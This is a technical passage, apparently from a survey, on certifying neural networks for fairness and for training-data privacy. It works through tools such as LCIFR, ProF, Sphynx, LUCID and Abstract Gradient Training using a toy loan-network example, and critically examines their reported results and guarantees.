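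Researchers disagree about where a population model should come from. Bastani and colleagues say it is easy to get by fitting a statistical model to the data. Boetius and colleagues do this for their benchmark but advise against it in practice, at least with the network's training data. They recommend that domain experts build the model, and suggest that an auditor could deliberately choose a population that makes the network look bad. The expert's task is harder for equal opportunity, because the model must also describe who would repay.

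Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive, which removes the need for a model of the population. The bank can withdraw the network if it turns out to be unfair, but by then the network will already have made unfair decisions. The guarantee also assumes that the applicants are drawn independently from a population that doesn't change.

Another reply is to certify a whole set of populations. Suppose the bank trusts its model of each group only up to a distance t, meaning that the true probability of any event differs from the modelled one by at most t. This is called total variation distance. Each approval rate can then be wrong by at most t. In the second population, where the rates are 50% and 55%, the network passes for every population in the set if

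(0.5 − t) / (0.55 + t) ≥ 0.8,

which holds for t up to about 0.033. The certificate therefore survives small errors in the model. It does not extend to the first population, in which group 0's incomes are a distance of 0.3 away.

Mintong Kang and colleagues developed a certificate of this kind in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022). They use a different distance measure, Hellinger distance, and consider every population within a chosen distance of the training data in which all groups have the same rate of good outcomes. Their certificate is an upper limit on the model's average loss on any of those populations. It does not directly limit the ratio of approval rates, so it could not replace a four-fifths test.

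The user still has to choose the distance. A larger distance covers more possible populations but makes the certificate harder to obtain. The user also cannot prove from past data how different next year's applicants will be.

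## Training and repairing networks so that fairness can be proved

Most of the networks in the previous sections were unfair for some inputs, as we would expect from ordinary training. Such training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training data, so if the protected attribute helps even slightly, the weights on that attribute move away from zero.

Untrained networks are much easier to verify. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, gave Fairify a network for the Adult census data whose weights were still close to zero. Fairify proved all 16,000 boxes fair in 38 minutes. On a trained network for the same task, it checked only 21 boxes in 178 minutes, finding unfair pairs in 15 and leaving six undecided. But the untrained network was only 75.4% accurate, the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

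Training a network to reduce bias, without proving that the result is fair, can leave unfair pairs behind. Huang and colleagues found some in networks that developers had retrained with bias-mitigation methods. CertiFair added a training penalty meant to make more of a network provably fair, and researchers have since tried several other approaches.

### Encoding similar people alike

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, split the model in two. An encoder turns a person's record into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier makes the decision from that list. This suits a company where one team holds the data and other teams build models from it. A regulator decides who counts as similar, for example people who match on every category except race and whose numerical features differ only slightly. The tool, LCIFR, then works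 as follows:

1. The data team trains the encoder. Training repeatedly searches for a similar person whose encoding is far from the original person's, then adjusts the encoder to bring the two closer. A weight γ balances this aim against accuracy.
2. For each person, the data team solves a MILP to find ε, the most that any number in the encoding can change when a similar person replaces the original one.
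3. The classifier's owner receives the encoding and ε, and uses another MILP to check that every encoding within ε gets the same decision.

If the check succeeds, everyone similar to that person gets the same decision, so the certificate is local. The classifier's owner needs neither the original record nor the similarity rule, but has to trust the data team to apply the rule. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the team ignores it.

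In the loan network, the hidden unit can serve as the encoder, and the classifier approves if the hidden value is at least 0.3. An applicant with x = 0.7 and a = 0 has a hidden value of 0.4. Changing a to 1 raises it to 0.8, so ε = 0.4, and a certificate requires the same decision for every hidden value from 0 to 0.8. The classifier rejects values below 0.3, so the applicant gets no certificate, even though the bank would approve both versions of the applicant. If training cuts the attribute's weight from 0.4 to 0.04, the range shrinks to 0.36–0.44 and the applicant gets a certificate.

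The table shows results on test data when similar people may differ only in the listed attributes. The task for the Health dataset is to predict patients' mortality from insurance claims.

| Dataset (attributes) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS (race) | 65.6% | 66.3% | 90.9% | 100% |
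| German Credit (gender) | 76.0% | 75.5% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Health (gender, age) | 80.7% | 80.9% | 64.1% | 99.8% |
| Law School (race, gender) | 84.4% | 84.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |

Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low Law School figure to a small γ, which enforced the rule only weakly. The models were small, with a linear classifier and at most 20 hidden units in the encoder, and a certificate took about a second or less on average. In a separate test, they trained an encoder on the Health data and reused it for five new prediction tasks, and between 86% and 98% of people still received certificates.

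Similarity is harder to define for images because no simple range of pixel values describes the same face with a different skin tone. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) instead use a generative model to describe the set of similar images. They report increasing certified fairness by up to 90% without a significant loss of accuracy.

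### Starting fair and staying fair

Zhang and Sun aim for a guarantee over the whole input space. Their method has two parts:

1. Start with small random weights and use Fairify to prove that the untrained network is fair.
2. During training, randomly replace some people's protected attributes with other values. Choose the probability of replacement so that the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out on average.

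Suppose the bank codes the loan attribute as −1 or +1 and starts its weight at zero. The attribute then doesn't affect any applicant's score, so it doesn't affect the network's error either. Training on each applicant raises or lowers the weight, depending on the error and the attribute's sign. If a coin toss sets the sign, an increase and a decrease are equally likely, and the expected change in the weight is zero.

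The theorem states that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair", but an actual update can still move the weight. Zhang and Sun train on batches of 64 people, and 64 coin tosses split evenly only about 10% of the time. Even then, the errors may not cancel, because they differ in size. Zhang and Sun show that large deviations become less likely as the sample grows, but never impossible. A tiny influence is enough to break dependency fairness, as in the loan network with a weight of 0.001, so the theorem does not support their stronger claim that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair on every input.

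Zhang and Sun checked the trained networks with a test instead of Fairify. They changed the protected attribute of each person in the test set and looked at whether the decision changed. It never did, on any of the six datasets. This is good evidence about people like those in the test sets, but it does not prove fairness for the rest of the input space.

| Dataset (attribute) | Accuracy, untrained fair network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
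|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 75.4% | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 71.0% | 89.00% | 88.51% |
| German Credit (gender) | 75.55% | 75.50% | 75.00% |
| COMPAS (race) | 55.6% | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Health (gender) | 68.0% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Law School (gender) | 73.7% | 84.41% | 84.40% |

Zhang and Sun report that after ordinary training on the Law School dataset, only 25.60% of the test set passed the attribute-changing test, so the other 74.40% of people would get a different prediction if their gender changed.

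That 74% may be the share of people without a certificate. Ruoss and colleagues had already reported certifying 25.6% of people in this dataset after ordinary training, when both race and gender could vary. The two papers also report the same figure for LCIFR on Law School, 51.1%, although their test sets differ in size, so Zhang and Sun may have reused the earlier results. The network may treat some of the people without a certificate fairly, as in the case of the loan applicant with an income of 0.7.

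The accuracy figures also make a true rate of 74% doubtful. Fair training removed gender's influence on test-set predictions and barely changed accuracy, which would be surprising if changing gender had previously reversed three-quarters of the predictions.

### Repairing a finished network

A bank that bought its network from a supplier may be unable to retrain it from scratch. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, adjust an existing network using 100 people from the training data, plus up to 500 labelled examples to preserve accuracy. Their tool, ProF, works in two stages:

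1. For each of the 100 people, use bound propagation to find the range of each value entering the last layer, across everyone similar to that person. Adjust the earlier layers to narrow these ranges.
2. Use a MILP to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts the scores of everyone similar to a given person on the same side of zero. The solver can choose approval or refusal for each of the 100 people.

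The second stage bounds the values entering the last layer with linear expressions in the inputs, because using a separate range for each value would force larger changes than necessary. The MILP uses only one binary variable per person, however large the network is.

The loan network shows why the first stage matters. At an income of 0.5, the hidden value is 0 for a = 0 and 0.4 for a = 1, and only the applicant with a = 1 gets a loan. The smallest repair to the last layer lowers its constant from −0.3 to just below −0.4, so that the bank refuses both. But this moves the unfair range without narrowing it, and the network is now unfair at incomes from just above 0.5 to just above 0.7. Reducing the attribute's weight in the first layer would narrow the range.

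ProF's proof covers only the 100 people and those similar to them. The repair reduced the number of those 100 treated unfairly from an average of about nine to zero. Ma and colleagues tested whether the repair helped anyone else by trying every value of the protected attribute for every record in each dataset.

| Dataset (attribute) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unfair records before | Unfair records after |
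|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 85.24% | 82.50% | 2.74% | 0.79% |
| Adult (age) | 85.24% | 83.67% | 21.64% | 0.83% |
| COMPAS (race) | 73.85% | 72.47% | 8.77% | 0% |
| COMPAS (age) | 73.85% | 70.28% | 44.86% | 0.49% |
| German Credit (gender) | 72.67% | 69.67% | 2.60% | 0% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 89.53% | 89.35% | 1.12% | 0.29% |

Repairs took 18 seconds on average and clearly helped people outside the repair set, but they did not remove all unfairness. Ma and colleagues also ran four tools that search for unfair pairs. After the repair for race on the Adult dataset, one tool still found 74% as many unfair pairs as before.

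### Choosing an architecture that solvers handle well

The logic-gate networks of Kresse and colleagues make fairness easier to check, though they do nothing to make it more likely. Each gate takes two true-or-false inputs and applies one of 16 logical operations, such as AND. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each record into true-or-false values, such as "income is at least 0.5".
2. Connect the gates at random and keep the connections fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, and training adjusts the mixture. Each gate in the finished network performs a single operation.
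3. Give each class its own block of output gates. The class with the most "true" outputs wins.
4. Translate two copies of the network into logical clauses and ask a solver for an unfair pair.

Three clauses encode an AND gate with inputs p and q and output r: "r is false or p is true", "r is false or q is true", and "r is true or p is false or q is false". This translation is exact, so it introduces no loose bounds or rounding errors into the solver's work.

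The proofs cover every valid record, but usually only for decisions above a confidence threshold. One German Credit network with 50 gates per layer was proved fair with respect to age at every threshold, which amounts to a full proof of dependency fairness. Each query on that network took less than ten seconds.

On Adult, accuracy was 82.6% with 150 output gates and 83.4% with 300, but the larger output layer made verification much slower. Kresse and colleagues do not compare their networks with an ordinary network trained on the same data, but they report accuracies similar to those of the Adult and German Credit networks that Biswas and Rajan checked.

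An architecture can also enforce group fairness. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a layer that guarantees group fairness criteria while allowing the whole network to train by gradient descent. The user has to choose the criteria and tolerances.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Zhang and Sun report that their method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and ProF's average loss was 2.27 points. Both averages include larger losses. On COMPAS, for example, Zhang and Sun's method lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. The untrained network scored 55.6%, so fair training lost more than a quarter of the accuracy gained through ordinary training.

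A constant network, which gives everyone the same output, is perfectly fair and can still have high accuracy on unbalanced data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is a better check of usefulness because it is 50% for any constant two-class network. On Health, LCIFR certified 99.8% of people while balanced accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 77.1%, so a network can be both useful and certified for nearly everyone in a test set.

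The German Credit results were the opposite. Under a stricter rule that also let numerical features vary, LCIFR raised the certified share from 68% to 95.5%. Accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, below the 71% that calling every applicant a good risk would have achieved, and balanced accuracy fell from 69.2% to 49.8%. Together, these figures imply that the network called 196 of the 200 test applicants good risks, so most of its certificates provide very little information.

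Ruoss and colleagues saw the same collapse when they increased γ on a dataset used to predict whether a US community has above-median violent crime. At γ = 5, they certified 61% of communities, up from 6%, with no loss of accuracy. At γ = 20, they certified all of them, but accuracy fell from 84% to 51% because the classifier just predicted the majority class.

ProF may have produced a nearly constant network too. Its repaired German Credit networks were 69.67% accurate, and labeling everyone in that dataset a good risk would be 70% accurate. Ma and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy or the share of applicants approved, so the question remains open. Zhang and Sun's results show milder signs of the same problem. Their network misclassified 98 people in the Adult test set whom other methods classified correctly, and all 98 had high incomes, the less common class.

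For dependency fairness alone, a developer can leave out the protected attribute, as in the attribute-blind loan network. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues compare their methods with such a network, so their results do not show whether those methods preserve more accuracy than leaving out the attribute. Leaving it out is not enough when the fairness rule also treats people with slightly different incomes or ages as similar. LCIFR and ProF can handle such rules, but on German Credit, adding this requirement increased LCIFR's accuracy loss from half a percentage point to six points.

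## Checking whether one person's record changes a classifier's answers

A fairness verifier compares a network's outputs for two applicants. Similar tools can check whether one person's record changes an applicant's label by comparing a network trained with that record to one trained without it. If both networks give the same label, an observer cannot tell from the label whether the record was in the training data.

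The constant and leaky algorithms showed that nobody can establish privacy from a finished network's weights alone. The two tools in this section, Sphynx and LUCID, therefore also need the training data and program to retrain the network with records left out.

### Leaving out one record

Suppose the bank trained the loan network on the records of 10,000 past borrowers. It could retrain the network 10,000 times, leaving out a different borrower's record each time, which would give 10,001 networks including the original. If they all give an applicant the same label, removing any one record would not have changed the label.

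Suppose also that retraining changes only the hidden unit's bias, which is −1 in the original network and between −1.02 and −0.98 in the retrained ones. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so no score changes by more than 0.02. A label can therefore change only if the applicant's original score is within 0.02 of zero, which means an income from 0.64 to 0.66 if a = 0, or from 0.44 to 0.46 if a = 1. All 10,001 networks give the same label on the other 98% of the income range in each group.

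Inside those bands, a single label can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. Suppose the bias would be −1.02 without Maria's record. An applicant with x = 0.655 and a = 0 has a score of 0.01 with her record and −0.01 without it. An attacker who knows the other 9,999 records and the bank's training program can train both versions, find an applicant like this one on whom they disagree, and submit that application. If the bank approves it, the attacker learns that Maria's record was in the training data.

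### Sphynx: predicting most of the networks

Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, turn the leave-one-out idea into a property that a verifier can check. The user chooses a set I of inputs and a label y. If the training set D has |D| records, the property requires that

all |D| + 1 networks give the label y to every input in I.

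Reshef and colleagues use three kinds of set:

- **One input.** The label for that input is then safe from membership inference.
- **Every input within 0.05 of a given one in each feature.** This is local robustness, required of all the networks at once.
- **Every input that differs from a given one only in a protected attribute.** This combines fairness and privacy, because neither the attribute nor any one training record may change the decision.

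The loan network passes the third check at an income of 0.7, where the scores stay between 0.08 and 0.12 for a = 0 and between 0.48 and 0.52 for a = 1. It fails at an income of 0.5, where even the original network treats the two groups differently.

For the Adult census data, the property covers 32,562 networks. Sphynx trains only some of them and predicts the range of the rest:

1. Train 400 networks, each without a different randomly chosen record.
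2. For each weight and bias, fit a probability distribution to the values observed so far. Use it to calculate an interval that should also contain the values in the untrained networks.
3. Train another 400 networks and recalculate the intervals. Stop when at least 90% of the intervals have almost stopped changing.

The intervals form a hyper-network, a network whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers. The loan example's hyper-network has weights of 2 and 0.4 and a bias of [−1.02, −0.98]. Sphynx makes its intervals wider than the range of observed values, because a later network's values may fall outside that range. Intervals that ran only from the smallest to the largest observed value contained 55% to 84% of all the networks, while Sphynx's contained 90% to 96%.

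Sphynx then checks the hyper-network with an extended version of the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. In a hyper-network, both the weights and the values they multiply are unknown, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Reshef and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. ReLU outputs are never negative either, so the lowest weight always gives the lowest product and the highest weight gives the highest. For the loan network's hidden unit, two linear inequalities are enough:

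2x + 0.4a − 1.02 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 0.4a − 0.98.

If no input in I can get a different label under these constraints, every network inside the hyper-network has the property.

Sphynx can fail to prove the property even when it holds, because a hyper-network also contains networks that no training run would produce. Suppose retraining gave just two networks for applicants with a = 0, one with an income weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and the other with 2.1 and −1.05. They give different labels only for incomes between about 0.643 and 0.65. But their hyper-network also includes a weight of 2 with a bias of −1.05, and 2.1 with −1, so it leaves the label uncertain for incomes from about 0.619 to 0.675, a range about eight times as wide.

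### How often Sphynx is right

Reshef and colleagues tested Sphynx on census, bank marketing and credit card data, with networks of 100 or 200 hidden units. Sphynx trained about 7% of the possible networks. For each network, the researchers checked 100 inputs with each of the three kinds of set and compared Sphynx's answers with those from training and verifying every network. Sphynx was right in 93.3% of cases, missed a true proof in 5.5%, and wrongly declared a network private in 1.1%. The rate of these false proofs was 9% in the worst setting.

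Training all the networks for one experiment took 19 to 52 hours on a GPU without Sphynx, and 2 to 3.3 hours with it. Sphynx also cut the time for each check from between five minutes and 5.6 hours to about a second. The saving of four orders of magnitude that Reshef and colleagues describe as overall applies only to the checks. For a single check on the smallest Adult network, the total time including training fell from 47 hours to 3.3, a factor of 14.

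The false proofs are the more serious errors, because a sound verifier never produces them. They arise because Sphynx aims only for a 90% chance that a randomly chosen untrained network lies inside the hyper-network. For the smallest Adult network, about 5% of the networks lie outside it, one for each of roughly 1,800 people. Many of those networks still give the same labels, so there are fewer false proofs than networks outside the hyper-network. But each network outside has at least one unusually high or low weight, so the unprotected people may well be those whose records affect training most.

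Even the 90% figure holds only if there are enough observed values to reveal the true distribution of each weight, and if Sphynx's method of fitting that distribution works. Reshef and colleagues support these assumptions with experiments, but acknowledge that the fitting step is not guaranteed to succeed.

Sphynx also checks only the inputs the user selects. Reshef and colleagues found their networks "very safe" against membership inference on the inputs they tested. But an attacker would look for inputs near the decision boundary, like the application that exposed Maria. Protecting against such an attacker requires a guarantee for every possible input.

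### Individual differential privacy

No useful classifier is likely to pass the leave-one-out test on every input, since retraining usually moves the decision boundary slightly. LUCID therefore adds random noise to some of the labels. Its guarantee is individual differential privacy, which Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Differential Privacy*, proposed as a less demanding form of differential privacy. Let D be the dataset that the bank actually holds. A randomised method M satisfies the definition if, for every neighbour D′ of D and every set S of outputs,

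e^(−ε) · P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S).

Ordinary differential privacy requires this for every pair of neighbouring datasets, but here one member of the pair is always D. Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that covering only these pairs is enough to protect individuals, because the bank answers questions only about the data it holds.

They illustrate the difference with the median of five records, each of which is 0 or 1. In the loan example, 1 could mean that a borrower defaulted. If the records are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, the median is 0 and changing any one record leaves it at 0, so the bank can publish it exactly. If the records are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the median is also 0, but changing one of the zeros would make it 1, so the bank has to add noise.

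The amount of noise depends on the local sensitivity, which is the most the answer can change when one record in the actual dataset changes. It is 0 for the first dataset and 1 for the second. Ordinary differential privacy typically uses the global sensitivity, which is the largest such change across all possible datasets. The global sensitivity here is 1, so the bank would have to add noise in both cases.

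The bank can treat a classifier's label the same way. If all |D| + 1 networks give an applicant the same label, the local sensitivity is 0 and the bank can return the label unchanged. Otherwise, it is 1 and the bank must add noise.

### LUCID: noise only below a confidence threshold

Running every application through all the networks shows whether they agree, but each answer took 25 seconds on average when Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) tried this in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*. Their tool, LUCID, instead calculates a confidence threshold for each label in advance. A label's confidence is its score minus the highest score of any other label.

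The threshold for a label is the highest confidence at which the original network gives an input that label but some retrained network disagrees. Above this threshold, all the networks agree. The loan network has only one score, so its confidence is that score's distance from zero, and the threshold is 0.02 for both labels. If retraining could move the bias only between −1.02 and −0.99, the threshold would be 0.02 for approvals but 0.01 for refusals. Using separate thresholds would then avoid adding unnecessary noise to refusals.

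When a user submits an application, LUCID works as follows:

1. Run the original network. If its confidence is above the label's threshold, return the label.
2. Otherwise, choose a label at random, making the network's own label e^(ε/2) times as likely as each alternative. With two labels, the network's label has a probability of 50% at ε = 0, 52% at ε = 0.2 and 62% at ε = 1.
3. Store any random answer and return it again if someone submits the same input. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat the query and work out which label came up more often.

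At ε = 0, a borderline loan applicant therefore gets a coin toss.

Calculating the thresholds is the difficult part. A MILP can compare the original network with one retrained network and find the highest confidence at which they disagree, but the bank would need one such calculation for every record. In one of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tests, this method covered fewer than 5% of the networks in eight hours. LUCID uses branch and bound on groups of networks instead:

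1. Combine all the retrained networks into one hyper-network and calculate its threshold. This may be too high but is never too low.
2. Divide the networks into clusters with similar weights, then calculate a threshold for each cluster's hyper-network.
3. Split the cluster with the highest threshold again. Stop when the highest threshold belongs to a single network, because no network in the remaining clusters can have a higher one.

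Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with four retrained networks. The hyper-network for all four has a threshold of 0.55. After the split, three of the networks share a cluster with a threshold of 0.21, and the fourth has a threshold of 0.52 on its own. Because 0.52 is the higher threshold, it is the answer, and LUCID does not need to analyze the other three networks separately. If LUCID runs out of time, it can use the highest remaining threshold, which is safe but adds more noise than necessary.

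LUCID also bounds the difference between each unit's values in the hyper-network and the original network, much as RaVeN does for two applicants. In tests on two networks, this made the calculation for a single hyper-network about 100 times faster. Where the difference is tiny, LUCID replaces the exact ReLU encoding with a looser one, which saves time but can raise the threshold slightly.

Unlike Sphynx, LUCID trains all |D| + 1 networks, so its thresholds do not depend on a prediction about networks it has not trained.

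### What LUCID costs

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on four two-label datasets, with training sets of 2,800 to 36,000 records. The tasks were to detect websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, detect Twitter spam accounts, predict income from the Adult data, and predict credit card defaults in Taiwan. The classifiers were fully connected networks with 100 to 200 hidden units and two small convolutional networks.

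The analysis took an average of 4.8 hours per network on a server with 128 processor cores. This apparently excludes training, because the analysis for one Adult network took only 0.3 hours in total, even though the LUCID experiments trained with 50 passes through the data. In the Sphynx experiments, training all the Adult networks with ten passes took at least 45 hours on a GPU. The bank has to do all this only once for each network, and LUCID then answers a query in about 0.16 milliseconds.

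The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across 11 networks. DP-SGD and ALIBI add noise during training. They cannot reach ε = 0, so their results in the first column use ε = 0.02.

| Method | ε = 0 (or 0.02) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every answer | 38.1 | 36.1 | 28.7 |
| Noise only when the networks disagree | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| LUCID | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
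| DP-SGD | 42.3 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| ALIBI | 28.6 | 19.3 | 2.7 |

The second row shows the method that takes 25 seconds per answer. Comparing it with the third row shows how much using a threshold worsens the results by adding noise to many answers on which the networks agree.

LUCID's accuracy loss at ε = 0 averages 1.4 points, but it is 5.1 points on one of the cryptocurrency networks. The share of inputs that get a random answer is at least twice the loss, because a coin toss is right half the time. So at least 2.8% of the test inputs got a coin toss on average, and at least 10% did on that cryptocurrency network. On one Adult network, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.1%, so the original network must have been wrong on most of the inputs below the threshold.

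### Is the comparison with private training fair?

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen summarise the results as an accuracy loss of 1.2 points for LUCID and 12.7 for differentially private training. The second figure appears to average DP-SGD and ALIBI at ε = 0.2 and ε = 1. Much of it comes from three of the 11 networks, where private training produced accuracies of around 50%, no better than guessing. Without those three, DP-SGD's average loss at ε = 1 falls from 14.3 points to 3.9.

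DP-SGD may also have been poorly tuned. Raising ε from 0.2 to 1 allows much less noise, but it did not improve DP-SGD's average accuracy. Its networks for the Adult dataset scored 76.3% or 76.4% at both settings, about what a network would score by predicting a low income for everyone. ALIBI did much better at ε = 1, losing 2.7 points of accuracy on average, and was more accurate than LUCID on two of the 11 networks.

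The methods also guarantee different things. DP-SGD's guarantee covers the weights, so the bank can publish the network and let people query it as often as they like. It also holds whatever dataset the bank trains on. LUCID's guarantee is weaker in both respects, so its smaller loss of accuracy is not surprising. ALIBI provides label differential privacy, which is narrower than DP-SGD's guarantee in a different way: it protects the outcome in each training record, such as whether a borrower repaid, but not the borrower's other features or whether the record is in the dataset.

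LUCID is a reasonable choice for a bank that keeps its network on its own server and returns only decisions. Its results are no evidence that a bank can avoid DP-SGD's loss of accuracy if it wants to publish its network.

### Limits of the guarantee

At an income of 0.7 and a = 0, the loan network approves the applicant with or without Maria's record in the data. But the score is 0.1 with her record and 0.08 without it, so a bank that returned the score as well as the label would reveal whether she was in the data.

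**One dataset.** If the bank adds next month's borrowers and retrains, it needs a new analysis.

LUCID compares the full dataset with versions that each lack one record. This covers an attacker who wants to know whether Maria is in the data, but not one who knows that she is and wants to learn her income. To cover the second attacker, LUCID would have to compare datasets with different versions of her record. The guarantee does not extend to groups either. Ordinary differential privacy protects two people at 2ε because its definition can be applied to one change and then to the next. Soria-Comas and colleagues explain that this argument fails for individual differential privacy, which only covers changes to the actual dataset and so does not cover the second change.

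The theorem for LUCID gives a value of ε for each query, and these values add up. An attacker could submit 50 slightly different applications from the noisy band. At ε = 0.2 per query, the total would be ε = 10, which rules out very little. At ε = 0, the total stays at zero. A network trained with DP-SGD has a single ε that covers any number of queries.

**Reproducible training.** Sphynx and LUCID both rely on the same data and random seed always producing the same network. Rounding can differ between runs on a GPU, in which case the networks that the tools analyse are only examples of what training could have produced. Reshef and colleagues point out that varying the seed could reduce leakage, because it acts like noise, but neither tool's proof covers this case.

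### When the amount of noise reveals the data

A deeper problem is that individual differential privacy lets the amount of noise depend on the data. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced local sensitivity to this field and explained why adding noise in proportion to it can leak information (*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, 2011, the full version of a 2007 paper).

The two datasets from the median example show how. Suppose an attacker knows that four of the borrowers have the records 0, 0, 0 and 1, and wants to know whether the fifth defaulted. If the fifth record is 0, the local sensitivity is 0 and the bank publishes a median of exactly 0. If the fifth record is 1, the bank adds noise and publishes something like 0.37. The true median is 0 in both cases, but the presence of noise reveals the fifth borrower's record with certainty.

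This contradicts the claim by Soria-Comas and colleagues that their definition protects individuals as well as ordinary differential privacy does. Their definition compares the two datasets as if the bank would use the same amount of noise for both, but the bank would recalculate the noise for a different dataset. Nissim and colleagues propose a remedy called smooth sensitivity, which lets the noise change only gradually from one dataset to its neighbours.

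Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, used this weakness in an attack that recovers entire datasets. Their queries return 1 if more than a chosen number of records meet some condition, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker asks whether more than 40 borrowers defaulted. If the true number is at most 39 or at least 42, no single record can change the answer, so the bank returns exactly 0 or 1. If the number is 40 or 41, the bank adds noise. With ε = 0.001, the result could easily be −730, from which the attacker can infer that the number is 40 or 41. An answer without noise would have revealed only whether the number was above 40.

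An attacker can reconstruct any dataset with more than two records by varying the condition and the number, however small the total ε. Protivash and colleagues show that the attack works even if the bank always adds some noise, and that the definition itself makes this kind of leak unavoidable.

They attacked numerical queries, where noise is easy to see. LUCID returns only ordinary labels, so a single answer does not show whether it is random, and their experiments do not measure how much LUCID leaks. But LUCID's thresholds also depend on the training data. Suppose they are 0.02 with Maria's record and would be 0.05 without it. With her record, an applicant with a = 0 and an income of 0.665 has a score of 0.03, above the threshold, so the bank always approves the application. Without her record, the bias is −1.02 and the score is 0.01, below the threshold. The networks may all still agree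 on approval, but at ε = 0 the bank refuses the application half the time. An attacker who can work out both thresholds would know from one refusal that Maria's record is not in the data, even though LUCID certifies every answer at ε = 0.

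## Bounding every model that altered training data could produce

Sphynx and LUCID train hundreds or thousands of networks to cover datasets that lack one record. Retraining cannot go much further, because a bank with 10,000 training records would have to train about 50 million networks to cover the removal of every possible pair.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT; Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) covers all such cases in a single run by replacing each weight with an interval and carrying the intervals through every step of training. The resulting box, which gives a lower and upper bound for each weight, contains every network that training could have produced if someone had removed, replaced or altered up to n records. Sphynx's hyper-network is also a box, but Sphynx estimates its intervals from a sample of trained networks, while AGT proves that its intervals are wide enough to include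 every possible network.

The proof assumes that the starting weights, the order of the records and the training settings stay the same. If a bank reshuffles its data before retraining, the new model could fall outside the bounds.

### One training step

Training takes the records in batches. For each record in a batch, it computes a gradient, which measures how fast the error on that record rises as each weight increases. It then averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. AGT does the same with intervals:

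1. **Bound each gradient.** Push the weight intervals forward through the network, as in ordinary bound propagation, and then backward through the formulas for the gradient.
2. **Take the worst n changes in the batch.** For removals, the highest possible average comes from dropping the n lowest gradients, and the lowest from dropping the n highest. For replacements, also add n new gradients at the most extreme value allowed.
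3. **Update the interval.** Subtract the highest average, times the learning rate, from the lower end, and the lowest average, times the learning rate, from the upper end.

A replacement record could have a very large gradient, so the bank has to clip every gradient during training, limiting it to values between −κ and κ. It doesn't have to clip gradients if records can only be removed.

AGT also allows n changes in each batch, although the certificate covers only n changes in the whole dataset. This is sound because all n could fall in the same batch, but it makes the box larger than necessary.

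### A one-weight example

Suppose the bank trains only the income weight w of the loan network on one batch of five records, starting at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, let each record's gradient be w minus a target value, with targets of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4.

At w = 1, the gradients are −0.6, −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 and −1.4. Their average is −1, so ordinary training moves w to 1.5. If one record is missing, the average lies between −1.1 and −0.9, and w lies in [1.45, 1.55]. If someone could replace one record instead, and κ = 2, the average lies between −1.28 and −0.32, and w lies in [1.16, 1.64], an interval almost five times as wide.

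A second pass over the same five records, again with one removal, starts with the weight anywhere in [1.45, 1.55], so the average gradient lies between 1.45 − 2.1 = −0.65 and 1.55 − 1.9 = −0.35. AGT's new interval for the weight is [1.625, 1.875]. Retraining without each record in turn gives weights only from 1.675 to 1.825.

The interval is too wide because its upper end, 1.875, combines a starting weight of 1.55 with a gradient computed at 1.45, and no real training run has both. The error also compounds. After ten passes, AGT's interval is more than 11 wide, while the true range is never wider than 0.2.

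After two passes, however, the box is still useful. An applicant with a = 0 gets a loan if wx is at least 1.3. For any weight in the box, the model approves such applicants with incomes of 0.8 or more and refuses those with incomes of 0.69 or less, so removing any one record cannot change those decisions. For incomes in between, AGT cannot determine whether removing a record would change the decision.

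### Why boxes widen, and what a tighter one costs

More passes widen the box, as the example shows. Small batches widen it because each record has a larger share of the average. With 50 records in the batch, ten at each target value, the first interval would be about 0.008 wide instead of 0.1. Extra layers widen it because each one multiplies intervals by other intervals, once on the way forward and again on the way back. With many weights, the box is also wider than necessary because AGT picks the worst n records separately for each weight, although a real change affects the same n records for every weight.

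In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) tested AGT on more than five million American Express customer records. Certifying at least 95% of a four-layer network's test predictions against changes to 50 records required batches of more than a million records.

Sosnin and colleagues report that the interval version typically adds less than a twofold overhead to ordinary training, although in theory interval arithmetic takes about four times as much computation.

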